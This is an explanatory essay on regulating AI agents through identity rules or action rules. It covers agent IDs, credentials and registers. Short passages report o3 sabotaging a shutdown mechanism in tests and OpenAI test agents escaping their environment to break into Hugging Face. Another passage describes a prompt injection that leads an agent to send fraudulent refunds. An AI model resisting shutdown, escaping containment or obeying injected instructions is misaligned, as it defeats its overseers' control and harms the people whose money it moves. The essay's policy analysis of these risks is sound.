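# Regulating AI agents by who they are or by what they do

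## Two ways to regulate an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as making payments, placing phone calls or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Lawmakers can govern such systems with two kinds of rule. An identity rule sets requirements based on who or what is acting. It requires the agent, or some person or firm behind it, to register, hold a licence or identify itself. An action rule sets requirements based on the act, whoever performs it. Examples are a cap on the size of a bank transfer and a ban on late-night sales calls. Financial supervisors have debated a similar choice for years, and some of the most careful thinking on the subject comes from them.

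Suppose a small wholesaler of kitchen equipment has 2,000 overdue invoices. The owner subscribes to an agent, connects it to the firm's ledger, phone line and payment account, and tells it to collect the money. Over the next week the agent phones customers, takes payments from those who agree to pay, and refunds those the firm has overcharged.

Under an identity rule, the wholesaler does most of the compliance work before the agent makes its first call. It might have to enter the agent in a public register, or buy only from a firm licensed to run collection agents. The agent might have to show the phone carrier and the bank a credential, a digitally signed statement about the agent or the firm behind it that others can check. After that, the rule does not regulate individual calls.

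An action rule would regulate the calls, payments and refunds and ignore the papers. It might bar calls before eight in the morning, require each customer to confirm a payment on their own phone, and hold any refund over $500 until a person approves it. The same limits would apply to a human clerk doing the same job. The natural place to apply them is the point of effect, where an act changes something outside the agent. For the calls this is the phone network, and for the money it is the bank's payment system. The carrier and the bank then serve as gatekeepers, which are firms that an act must pass through and that the law can require to check it.

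Both rules can fail here. The agent might misread the ledger and charge 300 customers who have already paid. Registration would not prevent those charges, though it would tell the customers whom to complain to. Or someone might hijack the agent and have it send forty refunds of $490 to forty accounts that one person controls. Each refund is under the $500 limit, so $19,600 would go out before anyone checked who held the accounts.

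### Who is "who"?

The wholesaler's software is an agent because it can choose how to reach the goal it is given. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over. The owner chose the goal of collecting the debts, and the agent decides whom to phone first, what to say and whether to offer a discount. It may also recruit other AI systems as assistants.

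The "who" in an identity rule could be any of at least four parties. The agent is the running software. The principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the wholesaler. The agent provider is the firm that offers or operates the agent, and it sold the subscription. The developer trained the underlying model and may not know of either firm. Each transaction also has a counterparty, here the customer who answers the phone.

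The parties differ in what they know and what they can fix. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which developers understand their models' known failure modes but not how the models will be used, while users understand their own purposes but may not know the failure modes. The firms in between, which adapt the model to a task, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. No one in the chain has all the relevant knowledge. An identity rule that names only the principal therefore reaches the party who chose the task and can pay compensation, but it may miss the developer, who could repair the fault for every other customer. A rule that names only the developer may miss the principal.

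The vocabulary can mislead anyone reading European law alongside American proposals. In the EU's AI Act, as Reed and colleagues point out, "provider" means the developer of an AI system and "deployer" means the organisation that uses it (the wholesaler in the example). The Act has no legal category of "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats this as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems and an agent meets every element of its definition of one.

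### Rules aimed at the developer

Recent US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, apply to developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, counted three states with such laws by August 2026 (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text archived in AGORA, 2025). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

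From 1 January 2027, New York forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (General Business Law section 1428, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, New York State Senate, 2026). The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three points of contact, and failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. The state opened its filing portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This requirement is a form of registration, which means entry in an official list with no test of quality. Licensing is stricter because an authority grants permission only after a test and can later withdraw it.

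These laws have little bearing on the wholesaler. They bind the company that trained the model, and they are meant to prevent catastrophes in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. To cause that much damage, the agent would have to lose an average of more than $500,000 on each of its 2,000 invoices. Other rules can still apply to the agent. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes its duties on the developer in addition to whatever other law requires.

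Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that the law should apply to large developers as organisations because the alternatives become outdated or cover too much. A threshold on training compute misses small models that spend longer reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, would almost certainly have escaped an earlier Californian bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53, yet it could outdo many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Rules on uses can cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI "decisions" with a material effect on access to jobs and services, and they thought it could plausibly apply to a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media. Their own sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI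 models. SB 53 falls between their proposal and the compute thresholds they criticise, because it uses both a compute threshold and a revenue test.

The case against use rules applies only partly to action rules. The Texas bill tried to regulate the use of AI across whole sectors, so it needed a very broad definition of "decision". Phone calls and refunds are much narrower categories, and lawmakers understood them long before anyone built an agent. But one objection still applies. If a model has developed a tendency to deceive its users during training, checks on individual payments come late and detect little, and the users can't do much about it either. That is a good reason to regulate further up the supply chain.

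Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose relying on entity-based rules alone. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have tests of common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about agents in particular, because an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which a smaller company can supply. The wholesaler's agent became more dangerous when somebody connected it to the refund account, even though nothing about its developer had changed.

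The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers by intended use and potential harm. Intended use is a description that someone fixes in advance, whereas an action rule, in the sense used here, applies when an agent actually issues a refund. The Act therefore doesn't regulate by action in this sense, although *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) criticizes it for attending to what a system does rather than what it is.

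### How financial regulators draw the line

Financial regulators distinguish between entity-based and activity-based rules. Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, explain the difference in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022). They classify a rule by what it constrains and by what regulators look at when they set its level. An activity-based rule constrains one activity, and regulators set its level by looking at that activity alone. One example is a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, provided the cap varies only with the growth or riskiness of that type of lending. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities inside one firm. The standard example is a bank's minimum capital requirement, which links how the bank funds itself to how risky its loans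 are.

Combinations of activities matter because the same activity can be safe in one firm and dangerous in another, depending on what else the firm does. *Regulating fintech* (Restoy, 2021), a speech by the then chairman of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, illustrates this with lending. One firm might lend its own money while another makes an identical loan with money that depositors may want back tomorrow. A rule based only on the loan would treat the two firms alike and would not address the second firm's risk of a bank run.

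The full-length version of the three economists' paper, *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), argues that activity-based rules are right when an activity can fail even though the firms performing it do not, and entity-based rules when the failure of firms brings the activity down. The shorter version adds that, for activity-based rules to be practical, regulators must be able to constrain the activity effectively without reference to anything else the firm does. Since banking consists largely of combinations of activities, the economists put entity-based rules at the core of financial stability policy. They still favour using both kinds of rules, which they call a "belt-and-braces approach". The mortgage cap restrains the lending, and the capital requirement protects the bank if the loans go bad anyway.

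Both kinds of rule can also fail when business moves, which staff at the International Monetary Fund illustrated with a grid of activities and entities (IMF 2014). If a rule covers only one type of firm, the activity can move to another type, and if it covers only one activity, firms can switch to a similar one. The wholesaler could avoid either kind of rule without meaning to. A licensing rule for debt-collection agencies would miss a firm that collects its own debts with an agent, and a rule about phone calls would miss an agent that switches to text messages.

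Borio and colleagues argue that activity-based rules need not put competitors on an equal footing, although many people assume they do, and banks and regulators alike have adopted the slogan "same activity, same regulation". A regulator worried about the whole financial system may set stricter operating standards for a payment company with a large market share, because its breakdown would do more damage. The rule still covers only payments, but on this view the large company should carry a heavier burden than a small rival offering the same service.

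### What carries over to agents

The same method applies to AI agents, including the question of where trouble starts. A call at three in the morning is a nuisance whoever places it, and a carrier can block it without knowing anything else about the caller. Each of the forty refunds, however, is harmless on its own, and only together do they amount to theft. To detect it, someone has to link acts across accounts and over time, and perhaps across several gatekeepers, which requires a stable identity to link them to. I think this case is too small for a banking supervisor, but the same logic leads Borio and colleagues from single activities to whole firms.

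The reasons for putting entity-based rules first apply much less well to AI agents. In the BIS paper, an entity's failure means insolvency, or a disruption serious enough to affect financial stability. If the wholesaler's agent crashes, the invoices are delayed. The worry about agents is mostly that one will do the wrong thing while working perfectly. Restoy's speech is a better guide to harms of that sort. He defends entity-based rules for financial stability and competition, but prefers activity-based rules for consumer protection and the prevention of money laundering, where he sees no reason to treat providers of the same service differently. Most of what could go wrong with the 2,000 invoices falls in those last two fields. The stability argument might apply again if very large numbers of firms relied on the same agent at once.

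Banks are also easier for regulators to identify than AI agents are. A bank has a charter, a balance sheet and a supervisor who knows where to find it. Agents can start other agents, and the law must specify which of four parties it covers before it can constrain any combination of their acts.

The two pairs of terms also do not match exactly. A duty only to register is an identity rule, but it would not count as entity-based in the BIS sense because it does not constrain a combination of activities. The stricter standard for large payment companies is activity-based in that sense, but what it requires depends partly on who is acting.

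### Before, during and after the act

Rules also differ in when they apply, and for an agent there are four main moments. The first is entry, before the agent does anything, when a register or licensing authority admits it or one of the parties behind it. The second is the credential check, when the agent must show the bank or the phone network what it is or whom it acts for. The third is the act, when a gatekeeper can allow, hold or refuse the $600 refund. The fourth is liability, when courts award damages, regulators impose fines, or an authority revokes a registration, licence or credential so that others stop accepting it.

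Rules applied before an agent acts rely on a guess about what it will do. Rules applied afterwards can rely on the facts, but by then the money may be gone. Restoy makes this complaint about competition law, where cases decided after the event can come too late to prevent irreversible damage, and he wants limits set in advance for the largest technology firms. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine usually depends on what the responsible person could foresee and what precautions they took. This is difficult to apply to an AI agent that chooses its own means, because its actions are hard to foresee. A customer who cannot find out whose agent took the money also has nobody to sue, so identity matters as much after the event as before it.

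Some proposals combine registration with checks on what an agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a record that names the legal person answerable for an agent and sets out the limits of the agent's authority. When the agent attempts an act outside those limits, the act is refused or sent to someone for review, so the register entry still has some effect on the agent's 1,400th call.

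Familiar rules from outside AI turn out to be mixed in much the same way.

| Rule | What sets it off | What it demands | When it takes hold | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Driving on a given road | Staying under a number | The act | Action |
| Company register | Forming a company | Names, an address, officers | Entry | Identity |
| Driving licence | Driving on a public road | A driver who has passed a test | Entry, with checks later | Mixture, mostly identity |
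| Lower speed limit for learners, where one exists | Driving as a learner | Staying under a smaller number | The act | Mixture |
| Age check on a sale of alcohol | The sale | Proof of one fact about the buyer | Credential check, just before the act | Mixture |
| Know-your-customer rule at a bank | Opening an account | Proof of who the customer is | Credential check, before any payment | Mixture |

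Only the first two rows come close to regulating purely by identity or purely by action. The driving licence is the most familiar identity rule, but even it depends on an act, since only people who drive need one. The shop carries out the age check at the point of effect, but the result depends on who the buyer is. The shop needs to know the buyer's age but not their name.

The bank's duty to know its customers is the hardest rule to classify as identity-based or activity-based, and probably the most important for agents. Restoy counts money-laundering rules as activity-based because they apply to essentially every provider of financial services, whatever licence it holds. That is correct from the bank's side, but the same rule requires customers to identify themselves. A statute about payments can in this way oblige a bank to find out whose agent it is dealing with, and the wholesaler will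 experience it as an identity rule.

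## How an agent is identified

A bank that has to find out whose agent it is dealing with must decide what to ask for. An agent ID is an identifier with information about the agent or its principal attached. It can identify the wholesaler, the agent provider or the software, which can mean one running copy, the commercial product or the underlying model.

| The ID names | In the example | Useful for | Leaves open |
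|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The language model underneath | Finding every product with the same flaw | Whose agent made the call |
| The system | The collection product, with its instructions and tools | Looking up test results and past incidents | Which of its users is behind an act |
| The running instance | The copy working through the 2,000 invoices | Separating one hijacked copy from the rest | Who is responsible, unless someone has linked the copy to a person |
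| The agent provider | The firm that sold the subscription | Getting the agent switched off | What the customer told it to do |
| The principal | The wholesaler | Sending a complaint or a lawsuit | Which of the wholesaler's agents acted |

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) locate most identity-related weaknesses in the configured system. An attacker can insert new instructions into it, steal its passwords or abuse its tools without changing the underlying model or any ID assigned to that model. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and test results, but a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model running is the one it describes.

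Most organisations have not yet chosen between these options. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest lend them human logins. If the wholesaler's owner gives the agent a personal banking password, the bank attributes the agent's actions to the owner. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, the US standards agency NIST warns that lending agents human logins destroys accountability and is hardest to stop among consumers, where a business may be unable to tell the agent from the human.

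### IDs for running instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy, or instance, of an AI system its own ID. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or someone hijacks one of them. An API key can't reliably tell them apart, since it usually identifies a user or device, and only to one service. The proposal is modeled on aircraft tail numbers, which people can use to look up a particular plane's maintenance history and records about others of its type.

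An ID in this framework consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes can include almost anything relevant, such as past incidents, test results, the instance's current instructions, or the other instances it has created. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (a model card for the whole product), a database of incidents, and links to the instance's "ancestors" and "descendants".

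The firm that runs the system for its users would issue the IDs. Chan and colleagues call this firm the deployer, a word the EU's AI Act uses differently. The firm would create a new ID when a user opens a new session and keep the old ID when the user reloads a saved one. If the user forks the conversation by regenerating an answer, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the common ancestor.

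The agent would send its ID with each request, so its main readers would be the services it contacts, the other agents it talks to and its own user. Auditors and regulators might obtain the ID later from records. If an ID includes the user's identity, Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to show that part only to government authorities.

Chan and colleagues use a scam as an example of how the links would work. A user starts an agent, which creates sub-agents, perhaps at several different deployers, and each sub-agent makes fraudulent phone calls. The phone company stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agent to the agent that created it, and then to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the ID might only save time. They also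 concede that the scammer could choose a deployer that issues no IDs.

They admit several other weaknesses. People who run a model on their own hardware have no deployer to issue an ID. Someone can break an ancestor link by copying text from one session into another by hand, or build an agent from two deployers' instances so that neither deployer sees the whole agent. People can lend each other IDs. An ID's attributes can also be out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. And if IDs are easy to forge, they can lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to contest them.

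Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs where agents move large sums or contact people, rather than universal IDs. They want services to stay open to instances without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate.

### Why agents are hard to count

Instance IDs assume that someone can tell where one instance stops and another starts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which that becomes very difficult. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-source models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist. One of the connections was approved by an AI that identified itself as a version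 of the assistant, but nobody claims that AI, and it may have been working for someone else.

The wholesaler could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent divides the invoices among twenty copies, some of which hand their phone calls to a different company's model. These could count as one agent, twenty, or more. A copy may take all of the original's memory or only its instructions, and if two copies each take half the memory, it isn't clear which one continues the original. Some copies last for one phone call and others for the whole year. Over that year, the provider may replace the model, the instructions and the stored memory one at a time, until nothing original is left. Watching how copies behave isn't enough to tell whether they are the same agent, because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet read an agent's goals reliably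 from the numbers inside its model.

Humans are easier to identify than AI agents because each has one body. A registry could number every copy of an agent and record which copy started which. Investigators could then trace how the copies are related, but they would still not know which ones to treat as one actor.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties every act of an AI to a human principal, from thick identity. Thick identity sorts AIs themselves into separate, lasting actors, each with reasonably stable and coherent goals.

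The case for thin identity resembles the case for know-your-customer rules in banking. Courts need to know whose agent acted before they can punish deliberate misuse or consider whether someone was negligent, and a licensing scheme would need thin identity too. Thin identity won't come about by itself, because anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to want that agent to be hard to trace, and starting a new instance is much easier than stealing a human identity.

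Thick identity is a much more ambitious goal. Some principals are abroad, dead or broke, but Arbel and colleagues put more weight on the fact that even a careful and solvent principal can't foresee or watch everything an agent does. Employers have the same problem with their staff, so the law punishes a shop worker who commits murder as well as, or instead of, the shop. They argue that AI agents also make decisions no human reviews, in pursuit of goals no human fully chose, and that the law therefore needs a way to impose costs on the agent itself. Those costs have to fall on the right agent. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on. The law would have to treat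 them as two actors in the first case and as one in the second.

There is some evidence that the same question arises with AI. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an older OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added to the prompt that the computer held the model's only copy, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies as they care about themselves. The effect of a change in prompt wording is weak evidence for that, but it at least shows that what counts as "the agent" can affect what an agent does.

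The weaker claim is that legal penalties would deter an AI. Arbel and colleagues offer a simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. But an instance that closes when the last invoice is paid has little to lose from a fine next year, however well it responds to payoffs in a test. To give AIs something to lose, they propose an "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AIs run. It would hold property and act only through a digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to be careful about sharing the certificate, since an AI with other goals could spend the company's money, and badly run A-corps to go bankrupt. Over time, each surviving company would behave like one actor, and nobody would have to settle the philosophical question of how to count AIs. This prediction about how AIs would behave with property of their own could easily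 be wrong. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who favour IDs for agents, doubt that accountability requires legal personhood at all, and they warn that people might use it to offload their own liability.

Thin identity is enough for the 300 customers whom the wholesaler's agent charged twice, because it leads them to a company that can repay them. It helps less with the forty stolen refunds, because it leads to the wholesaler, who is the victim. Even knowing exactly which copy of the agent sent the money does not reveal who hijacked the agent. The accounts that received the refunds are a better lead.

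### A signed credential, step by step

Most of the proposals rely on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked keys and publishes one while keeping the other private. The signer uses the private key and a message to compute a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If even a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

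The first step is to issue the agent a credential. The agent's software creates a public key and a matching private key. The agent provider, acting as issuer in this case, confirms that the wholesaler is its customer and checks which product the agent belongs to. It then signs the credential, a short statement that links these facts to the agent's public key and includes an expiry date.

The agent also needs delegated authority, because a credential showing what it is gives it no authority over anyone's money. The wholesaler signs a grant allowing the agent to make refunds of up to $500 each, and $5,000 in total, until Friday. The agent may pass part of this authority on to a sub-agent, such as refunds under $100 on Tuesday's invoices. Authority can shrink at each step but never grow. If R₀ is the set of acts that the wholesaler may authorise, R₁ the set it allows the agent and R₂ the set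 that the agent allows the sub-agent, then R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀. Otsuka and colleagues call this rule scope attenuation.

The rule doesn't cap total spending when an agent creates sub-agents. The agent could give each of ten sub-agents a grant with the same $5,000 ceiling as its own. No sub-agent's grant would be broader than the agent's, but together the ten could pay out $50,000. To prevent this, the agent would have to divide its budget among them, or the bank would have to keep one running total for the agent and all its sub-agents.

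When a sub-agent wants to make a refund, it presents the bank with its credential and the chain of grants behind it. Many systems today use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A safer design has the sub-agent sign each request with its own private key, so that a thief who copies the token but not the key can't use it. NIST recommends one such method, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession.

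The bank then verifies every signature in the chain, back to an issuer and a principal whose keys it already trusts. It also confirms that no link has expired or been revoked, and that the refund falls inside the narrowest grant. If any check fails, the bank can refuse the request without considering whether the refund is a good idea.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If a credential expires after ten minutes, a thief can use it for at most ten minutes, though the legitimate agent must keep renewing its credential. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation.

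Revocation is for emergencies that can't wait for the grant to expire. If the wholesaler notices something odd on Wednesday and withdraws the grant, the withdrawal has no effect until the bank learns of it. The bank can check with the issuer before every payment, which takes time and fails when the issuer is offline, or it can keep a list of revoked grants, which may be a day out of date. It must also check every grant in the chain, or a sub-agent may keep spending under a grant whose parent the wholesaler has cancelled.

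### Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers

If a credential names the wholesaler, every customer and payment company can see who is behind the agent. Hadfield and colleagues describe a way to keep the principal traceable without naming it each time. The method came out of an August 2026 workshop, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry designed an ID system around what they call a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID.

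To get a PPID, an agent registers with a third-party registry and links itself to a legally responsible person or company. It can also file an "agent profile" there. The profile would list the agent's components (the underlying models, the evaluations they have been through, and the agent provider), identify its principal, and state the scope of its authority and who granted it. Other fields could cover the needs of a particular industry or briefly describe the agent's goal.

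The agent shows its PPID when it deals with someone, and the counterparty decides how much to check. A customer paying an $80 invoice might ignore the identifier or just confirm that it exists. A bank handling a $20,000 transfer might query the profile for proof of authority and the principal's name, and could refuse the transfer if the agent doesn't allow the query. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow, including the link between identifier and principal, and would release some or all of it through due process of law if the agent caused harm. A customer whom the agent charged twice could then get the wholesaler's name, even though the wholesaler hadn't disclosed it to everyone else.

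Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate. The comparison fits tracing but is a little misleading about "pairwise". A plate looks the same to everyone, whereas a pairwise identifier in existing login standards is different for each service, so that two services can't match their records. If agent PPIDs work that way, one bank could connect all forty refunds when they pass through its own systems. If a thief spread them evenly over ten payment companies, each would see four refunds under a different identifier, and only the registry or the escrow holder could link them all. An escrow that opens after harm would help to find the culprit but would be too late to stop the payments.

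The proposal also depends on how well the registry checks principals. If it accepts any name, its identifiers are worthless, but careful checks would give it a record of who runs which agent, which creates privacy risks. Copies also remain a problem. Hadfield and colleagues require the system to follow agents as they fork, clone and merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but give no method for doing this. An agent that exists for 20 milliseconds can't wait for a registry to examine its principal, so it would probably have to inherit its parent's link to the principal.

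They think all this could begin without new legislation, through voluntary use of existing and proposed standards. Voluntary use is easier to start, but a scammer has no reason to take part unless banks and phone companies turn away agents without an identifier.

### What a valid signature proves

If the mathematics is sound, a valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this message. If the issuer's signature on the credential is also valid, the issuer asserted that this key belongs with the facts in the credential. If the agent has just signed a new request, whoever sent it controls the key now.

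Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a counterparty can trust an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, come from its supposed author, and belong to the instance that presents it, and the counterparty must trust the author. Cryptographic signatures can detect alteration and forged authorship. Tying an ID to one instance takes more work, since an attacker can attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Cryptography can't establish whether the author is trustworthy. Even if all four conditions hold, the ID may be wrong because the author made a mistake.

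None of this shows that the act is wise, lawful or wanted. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden text telling the agent to send $490 to a new account, and the agent obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent still signs the refund correctly with its own key, and the amount is within the grant, so the bank's checks all succeed. Rechecking the agent's code and model, as the Coalition for Secure AI proposes, would catch an attacker who had replaced either one, but a malicious email changes neither. Otsuka and colleagues add that it is hard to guarantee in advance how even an honest agent will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

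There are two partial remedies. In one scenario that Chan and colleagues describe, a trusted third party reads the agent's interaction history as it runs and certifies that it contains no injected instructions. The third party would then see everything the agent had seen, including the customers' emails. The other remedy is to grant the agent narrower authority. If the grant has a total limit of $5,000 and the bank keeps count, the thief gets ten refunds worth $4,900 in total instead of all forty. The signature helps only by making that limit hard to forge.

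The wholesaler could also insist on approving each refund, which would be better evidence that somebody wanted it. But NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

### Where the standards stand

Engineers have good tools for proving which software is running, but much weaker ones for verifying long chains of delegation. Otsuka and colleagues compared the main standards in April 2026 and rated SPIFFE the most mature. SPIFFE checks where and how each process is running, then gives it a short-lived credential. This credential authenticates the container the agent runs in, whatever the agent then decides to do. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another, handles a single step of delegation well, but no deployed standard verifies a chain of several steps.

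NIST is still at an early stage with agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should stay fixed or change with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing. The listing also describes a planned project to demonstrate working methods. A second blog post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

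Guidance on the underlying credentials is further along. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes them as recommendations to government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. But Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

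Individuals can submit drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, without the organisation endorsing them. Two such drafts deal with agents. One, known as AIMS, combines existing standards into a fuller design covering an agent's whole life, but Otsuka and colleagues found its security sections unfinished. The other, Drake (2026), *Agent Identity Registry System*, expired on 31 October 2026. It would tie each top-tier identity to a physical security chip, so each would require its own device. Agents without a chip could still register at a lower level of trust. Drake also rejects the usual idea of revocation. An operator could cut the link to a stolen device, but the identity and its reputation would last forever.

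The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (lead editor Tobin South) in October 2025. It outlines the resources available for securing today's agents and sets an agenda for unsolved problems, including delegated authority. The foundation has also proposed "on-behalf-of" tokens, which would let a bank distinguish an agent acting for the owner from the owner. Otsuka and colleagues object that the proposal relies on asking a human for consent, which can't keep pace with agents working at full speed. In a March 2026 response to NIST, a community group at the foundation described the identity and access layer that agents depend on as "still maturing in its use and deployment".

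## Registers and licences for agents

A technical standard describes how an agent can identify itself, but nobody has to follow it. A register backed by law could make identification compulsory. Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who co-hosted the workshop on pairwise identifiers, is one of the main advocates of such a register. Her *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) defines registration as a requirement that a person, company, product or piece of property be known to a government agency before taking part legally in a country's life.

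Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace government registers back to the Qin dynasty, which imposed legal surnames in the fourth century BC to make people easier to tax and conscript. American agencies now register cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings. When Hadfield wrote, the United States had no register specific to AI. New York has since created one through its filing system, but it covers the largest developers, not agents.

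### Someone to sue

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an agent has a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. To pass, the agent would have to sign supply contracts, rent warehouse space and perhaps hire people. Suppose a small factory ships it 5,000 lamps and never gets paid. To sue, the factory needs a defendant, a court with authority over that defendant, and an address for delivering the legal papers.

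If the buyer were a company, the factory could look all this up. Companies must register an address and an official who accepts legal documents, so the factory wouldn't need to trace the shareholders. There is no equivalent for the agent. Hadfield calls it "glib" to answer that the user is responsible, because the factory may have no way of finding the user. She wants a public register because a private one would help only the parties who had agreed to its rules.

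The register would identify who receives court papers, but another law would have to determine who pays damages. Hadfield and Koh discuss two options. The law could make a person or company liable for everything each agent does. This raises the foreseeability problem that Reed and colleagues describe. It also goes further than the law on human agents, whose employers are normally liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority very unclear. The other option is to make the agent a legal person that can sue and be sued. It would then need its own property for a court to seize.

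Some legal scholars think existing law needs less change. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises several of them, including Maarten Herbosch, who argues that tort law needs only targeted refinements, such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. This is compatible with a register, since a factory that can't find the defendant can't benefit from even a perfect liability rule. The same summary covers Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after the user takes it on. A developer might configure a shopping agent to favour shops that share their revenue with the developer, and a register that listed only the user would omit the developer's role.

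A lawsuit from November suggests that registration matters least for the most prominent companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The state did not need a register of agents to find the defendant, but OpenAI's admission helped. A smaller or less candid owner might have stayed hidden for much longer.

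### The off-switch

Registration also needs enforcement, and Hadfield would make the people who deal with agents responsible for it. The idea began with Hadfield's 2023 proposal, written with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, to register the most advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model was, what data and tests they had used, and what risks they knew of. They wouldn't have to meet any standard. But commercial buyers would face penalties if they used a model without checking its registration, just as employers do if they don't check that a new employee may legally work.

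Hadfield extends this duty to the counterparties of agents, though in less detail. For the wholesaler, it might work as follows. The agent provider registers the collection agent. The law forbids banks to take instructions from unregistered agents, so the bank checks the register before it carries out a refund. If the authorities find that the agent has broken the rules, they revoke its registration, and the bank refuses the next refund. The software still runs, but it can no longer move money, so the wholesaler has little reason to keep paying for it.

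The authorities don't have to find the computer the agent runs on. The bank does most of the enforcement at its own expense, and a foreign provider that wants American customers has the same reason to register as a domestic one. If somebody notices the hijacked agent after its tenth refund, revocation can't recover the $4,900 already gone, but it can save the remaining $14,700.

As with any revoked credential, this works only if the bank checks often. For models, Hadfield suggests that buyers might have to check at every call, and agents would need something similar. Frequent checks look technically manageable. Arbel and colleagues expect each one to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Even at 300 milliseconds, checking once for each of the 2,000 invoices would add ten minutes to the week's work. They also note that Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, has handled more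 than four billion status requests a day.

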